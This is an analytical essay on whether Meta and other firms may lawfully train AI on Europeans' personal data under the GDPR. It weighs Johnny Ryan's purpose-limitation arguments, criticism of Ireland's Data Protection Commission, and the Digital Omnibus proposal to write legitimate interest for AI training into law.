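Others had already objected to the plan on grounds of purpose limitation. noyb devoted a section of its complaint to the issue, arguing that Meta wanted the posts merely because it "happens to possess" them, which does not link AI training to running a social network. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) that training "may not ordinarily be seen to be compatible" with the original purposes. Hamburg's regulator argued in Cologne that Meta had stored the posts for communication on its platforms. Meta knew it had to address the issue, since the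 documents it updated for the DPC included a compatibility assessment.

Ryan would make this secondary argument the main one, which would change the case in two ways. First, Meta could pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still lose. Second, Meta's improvements to its safeguards would help it less. Safeguards count in the compatibility test too, but a good opt-out counts heavily in the balancing test. It does not bring AI training any closer to the reason someone posted a holiday photo in 2011.

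The remedy could also depend on the problem. Meta can fix a flawed legal basis by asking for consent or improving the opt-out. If the problem is incompatible reuse, a regulator could allow training on posts written after a clear notice and require fresh consent for older ones. That would cost Meta more than a better form but far less than losing all its European data.

noyb asked the DPC to demand Meta's record of processing, which Ryan had urged the Commission to obtain in 2022, and said an earlier version was only four pages long. That length, for a company of Meta's size, supports Ryan's suspicion that the record was incomplete, but it does not show what Meta's records looked like by 2025.

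His claim that the companies' data are "ill-gotten" also resembles noyb's argument that Meta had no valid legal basis for collecting much of its data. That argument is stronger for tracking data than for public posts, because Meta had to store and display posts to provide the service users had signed up for, whatever it did wrong with advertising.

### After training began

The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. The regulator did not mention the findings in either of its two major announcements about AI training since then, in September and December 2026. In its review of five years of AI supervision, the Data Protection Commission (2026) named the use of legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area of focus. It said it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and obtained significant improvements,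 including on legal basis. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

In its December statement, the DPC said that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, partly because people who write to the user of an AI agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. The grandmother in the family photos is in a similar position, except that the photos are public. The DPC has not extended its objection to public posts, and continues to remind people that they can opt out.

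Other companies have had mixed results. In August 2024 the DPC took X to the Irish High Court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed not to use public posts it had gathered from Europeans that summer. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced in September that X had made the promise permanent, which ended the case. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether X's training was lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Google has faced a narrower inquiry into whether it had to assess the risks to people before it used Europeans' data to develop its PaLM 2 model. LinkedIn consulted the DPC first and then, like Meta, went ahead under legitimate interest with an opt-out. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) described both companies as "emboldened" after regulators had stopped such training the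 year before.

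## Irish enforcement, the proposed change in the law and European competition

Purpose limitation protects people only if a regulator enforces it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is primarily responsible for enforcing it against most of the companies Ryan accuses, but he considers the DPC too close to the industry to do so. The EU is also considering a change to the law that would make AI training on personal data easier to justify, and Ireland has chaired the member governments' talks on it since July 2026.

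### The charges against the DPC

On 24 March 2026 Ryan spoke to the justice committee of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, and outlined his statement in posts that afternoon (johnnyryan, 2026). He said ICCL had new information about how Ireland had recruited a former Meta spokesperson as a data protection commissioner. He also accused the previous commissioner of resisting an investigation of Meta and then joining Meta's "primary law firm".

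The new commissioner is Niamh Sweeney, one of three who lead the DPC. According to The Record, she worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021, ran public policy for WhatsApp across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and lobbied for Facebook in Ireland. In autumn 2025 ICCL complained to the European Commission that the selection process had been unfair. One member of the interview panel had worked as a lawyer for large technology companies, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. The department replied that Ireland's public appointments service had recommended Sweeney after an open competition. RTÉ reported that the European Commission first said it had no power to intervene but by November, according to a letter RTÉ had seen, had "started an exchange" with the Irish authorities.

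A former colleague of Niamh Sweeney wrote in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset* that she could strengthen the regulator. That is plausible, since she knows how Meta, her former employer, works, and ICCL has not shown that she favours the company. But ICCL's complaint does not depend on proof of favouritism, because the group says EU law requires regulators to be "above any suspicion of partiality". The suspicion extends beyond privacy campaigners. *Ireland’s EU presidency will underline how out of touch we are* (2025), from the Martens Centre, a centre-right think tank, predicted that other countries would see the appointment as Ireland "doubling down" on its relationship with US technology companies.

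Ryan says the previous commissioner, Helen Dixon, "tried to sue all other EU data authorities" to avoid investigating Meta's use of intimate data. The DPC did sue the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members are those authorities, under her leadership, and it lost in January 2025. Ryan leaves out the DPC's stated reason for suing, that the EDPB had no power to order a national regulator to open an investigation.

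Dixon has joined the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran to advise clients on digital regulation, according to RTÉ's *Helen Dixon joins law firm Mason Hayes & Curran*. She had left the DPC two years earlier and had since been a telecoms regulator, a post she gave up in February 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Former data protection commissioner Helen Dixon joins Mason Hayes & Curran*. The law firm directory Legal 500 confirms that Mason Hayes & Curran acted for Meta in major proceedings over data transfers. But it also lists Meta as a client of another Irish firm, Arthur Cox, so the description of Mason Hayes & Curran as Meta's "primary" firm is Ryan's own. Dixon's new job is not evidence about the decisions she made as commissioner, though it will not reassure people who already distrusted them.

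Ryan's criticism that the DPC has not completed its inquiries into Google is more damaging because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The DPC opened an inquiry into Google's advertising auctions in May 2019, after a complaint from Ryan, and another into location data in February 2020. By the end of 2025, the DPC had fined Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, but not Google. There may be good reasons for the delay, but without a draft decision from the DPC, the EDPB has no dispute to settle.

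### The DPC's answer

The DPC has imposed some of the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its critics say that the DPC had proposed no fine and that the EDPB made it impose one. But other regulators raised no objections before the DPC fined TikTok in 2025, so Ryan's description of the record as "dismal" fits the years before 2024 better than those after.

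Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, defended it before another parliamentary committee in February 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that he rejected the criticism of Sweeney's appointment and asked whether the state should pay for legal teams to match those of the companies that challenge his decisions. He expected to lose some cases but thought most of the decisions were defensible. His answer helps to explain why enforcement is slow after a decision, but not why an inquiry into Google should take more than six years to reach one.

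The DPC can cite its record of supervising AI products. Unlike a fine imposed years later, supervision can change a product before anyone's data goes into it. However, it rarely settles whether a company was entitled to use the data, which is the question Ryan wants decided.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In the version that member governments agreed on 21 October 2026, it became Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of that version, notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest but that its use has been legally contested.

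In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the clause "digital expropriation" and says it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if the use had something to do with AI. KIberblick notes that a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because legitimate interest requires it. KIberblick's reading fits the wording better, but noyb's fear is realistic, because a company could argue in court that lawmakers wrote the clause with AI training in mind and had already judged it acceptable in general.

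The governments' version also weakens one safeguard by replacing the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object with a reference to the existing, conditional right in Article 21. noyb says the reference adds nothing, since Article 21 applies anyway.

The Commission also proposed a new exception for special category data, Article 9(2)(k), because legitimate interest does not cover such data. According to KIberblick, the governments' version would cover sensitive data that ends up in a training set incidentally, but not data a company set out to collect. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. For Meta, this would largely replace the Cologne court's disputed reasoning about sensitive posts with a clear rule.

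Article 88c would formally leave Ryan's central argument intact, because it supplies only a legal basis and keeps purpose limitation in place. A less noticed part of the Commission's proposal could weaken the argument more. It would define scientific research to include work with a commercial aim, and treat reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose without the usual test. A company could then try to present developing its model as research.

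### How the AI clause returned

ICCL opposed the change before the Commission had formally proposed it. When drafts leaked in November 2025, ICCL, noyb and EDRi sent the Commission an open letter, as Agence Europe's *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens* reported. According to CADE's *Civil society groups warn EU*, the groups objected to wider exemptions for AI training under legitimate interest and to narrower definitions of personal and sensitive data. In an article with Georg Riekeles that month, Ryan also charged that the change would legitimise "ill-gotten" data.

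For a while the groups seemed to be winning. In February 2026 Europe's data protection regulators said the new legal basis was unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April the governments' draft dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the removal as final.

Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, on 1 July. That autumn noyb published a leaked paper, described in its *KI* (2026), in which the Irish presidency reintroduced an AI clause. The governments approved one in October. Their text goes against the open letter on AI but largely matches it on the definition of personal data, which they left unchanged. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against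 the whole package, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both can be true, since Germany's main objections concerned other parts of the text, such as its protection of trade secrets.

Before the presidency began, Ryan argued in an interview with EUobserver that Ireland could not be trusted with technology files because Meta, Google and Apple have their European headquarters there, and that it should step aside from those files (EUobserver, *Ireland's EU presidency raises conflict-of-interest concerns over Big Tech regulation*). In July he signed an open letter from more than 50 academics that asked for the same thing and proposed that Lithuania take over (The Good Lobby, *Can transparency compensate for a conflict of interest*). Ireland did not step aside (Dempsey and Marchese, *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, 2026). Around the end of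 September, Google hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the presidency while protesters stood across the street (The Brussels Times, *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks*, 2026).

Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland misses where Europe's digital agenda is really set* answers that countries often chair talks on matters that affect them. France led negotiations on farm policy in 2022 although it receives more EU farm money than any other country, and nobody asked it to withdraw. The comparison is fair on economic interest, but Ireland also acts for the whole EU in enforcing the law under negotiation, and France had no equivalent role in farm policy. The AI clause returned under Irish chairmanship, which suggests that a presidency can influence what governments discuss, though the clause needed the votes of many other countries.

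The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them. Parliament and the governments can negotiate a final text only after that position is agreed. Lithuania takes over the presidency from Ireland in January, so the country the academics proposed will lead those talks for the governments anyway. As of early December 2026, the GDPR's rules on AI training have not changed.

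### Would enforcement make room for European companies?

The Irish ministers who promoted the Omnibus say it will help European business. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Thomas Byrne, the minister for European affairs, as saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Ryan, by contrast, has argued for years that European companies stay small because larger companies break the law, and that enforcing the law would help the smaller companies more than loosening it would.

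In a speech in Berlin in April 2024, published as Ryan (2024), *The Six Horsemen of the Digital Apocalypse*, Ryan said that a company that uses data from one line of business in another can extend its dominance from market to market in a "cascading monopoly". Suppose a company that runs the leading social network enters online classified ads. It already knows what millions of people like and where they live, while a new classifieds company must learn this from its own customers. The large company wins the second market, collects more data there, and is better placed to enter a third.

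*Creating the Space for Competitive and Resilient Digital Europe* (Ryan, Kartte and Kuzev, 2024) proposes a taskforce of senior enforcement officials from across the European Commission. The taskforce would press Ireland and Luxembourg to apply purpose limitation to the largest companies, with legal action against the two countries if necessary. Competition officials reviewing a merger would also examine the companies' records of what they do with personal data. These measures are expected to create "space" in the market for smaller European companies. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, published the paper. ICCL's *Enforce's recommendations to Ursula von der Leyen on Tech* (2024) includes the letter that sent it to the Commission's president, who belongs to that party.

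By November 2025 Ryan had gone further, writing with Riekeles that enforcing purpose limitation alone would "effectively break up every giant US tech firm". That is an overstatement, because the rule would not make Google sell YouTube. It could stop Google from using YouTube data in unrelated services unless users gave permission. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has required much the same separation unless users consent, and the companies it covers have not broken up. Ryan could argue that this is because they have not complied properly, which the Commission's 2025 fine against Meta partly supports.

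The argument is also weaker for AI than for advertising. Targeted advertising is valuable because it uses detailed knowledge of individuals, whereas a language model needs a great deal of good text, which can come from anyone. If Mistral could build a better model than Meta's without social media posts, as noyb says, taking them away from Meta would not help Mistral much. Ryan's argument depends on the data mattering a great deal to competition, while noyb's argument about necessity is strongest if the data matters little. Both arguments could still hold if posts add little to a general model but a lot to products built on it, such as an assistant that adapts to its user.

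Other things hold European companies back too. The 2024 paper notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 70% of Europe's cloud market and that the largest European provider has 2%. Cloud companies compete mainly on data centres, software and price, none of which depends much on reusing personal data. noyb itself says that most EU companies lack both the capital and the data to compete with their American rivals.

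Ryan and colleagues say their plan would not burden small companies, which "petty GDPR enforcement has terrorised", because regulators would pursue the largest technology companies. That is true of fines and inspections, but if a court ruled that training AI on old customer data breaches the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, the ruling would also bind a Spanish bank or a Danish software company that wanted to train on its own records.

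Riekeles and Ryan also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models surprised the industry in 2025, as evidence that strict rules do not prevent innovation. China checks AI services before they launch, but largely to control their output to the public, so the example is weak evidence about limits on reusing data. The article does not mention that China blocks Facebook and Google's main services, and that Chinese companies have had a large home market with little competition from them. This fits Ryan's wider argument better, though few people in Europe would want to create space for local companies by those means.

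### Startups and the case for a clear rule

Some European AI startups want to use legitimate interest, the legal basis that Ryan opposes, because a startup that scrapes the web cannot realistically ask for consent as a social network can. Such a startup therefore depends on legitimate interest far more than Meta does. If regulators made that basis hard to use, established platforms might adapt more easily than newcomers.

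The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, concluded in June 2026 that writing the legal basis into law would be an improvement. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, an American blog that favours the reform, argues similarly that lawmakers needed to settle questions the EDPB had left open. A small company cannot easily pay lawyers to predict how more than two dozen national regulators will apply a balancing test, and investors may avoid a product whose central model might be unlawful.

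Ryan and noyb can reasonably reply to the startups that giving every company the same permission most helps those that already have the data. Google and a new company in Lisbon would both be allowed to train on old emails and posts, but only Google has them. The governments do want the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium companies, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

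The new clause may provide less legal certainty than its supporters hope. Companies would still have to balance interests, and courts would have to decide how much the clause changes the balance. White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, wrote that the Commission's original AI proposals create more problems than they solve. According to Truth on the Market, regulators who read the GDPR broadly are likely to read its new exemptions narrowly.

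Ryan could also accept much of what the startups want without giving up his main argument. Purpose limitation restricts Meta's use of old posts more than a startup's use of text it gathers for training. A clear legal basis, combined with strict enforcement of purpose limitation, would help newcomers and still restrict the platforms. Ryan has not proposed this, and he opposes the Omnibus without distinguishing between startups and platforms. The combination would fit his aim of creating space for European companies better than rejecting the new legal basis for everyone.

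### Could enforcement burst an AI bubble?

Ryan claimed in his December 2025 Guardian column that European enforcement could burst the US AI investment bubble. The claim has some logic, because the EDPB considers orders to delete a model possible, and such an order against a leading developer would alarm its investors.

Whether there was a bubble is a separate question. Riekeles and Ryan cited an estimate that language models had brought in $0.24 trillion over the previous year and cost $1.5 trillion to develop and run. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, has since counted a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than professional forecasters had predicted for the end of the year. That weakens the suggestion that demand is imaginary, but it does not show that the companies will earn back what they spend.

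AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November, but investors gave different reasons from Ryan's. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. European data protection law was not among these worries. Two weeks before the 5 November fall, EU governments had agreed to make AI training easier.
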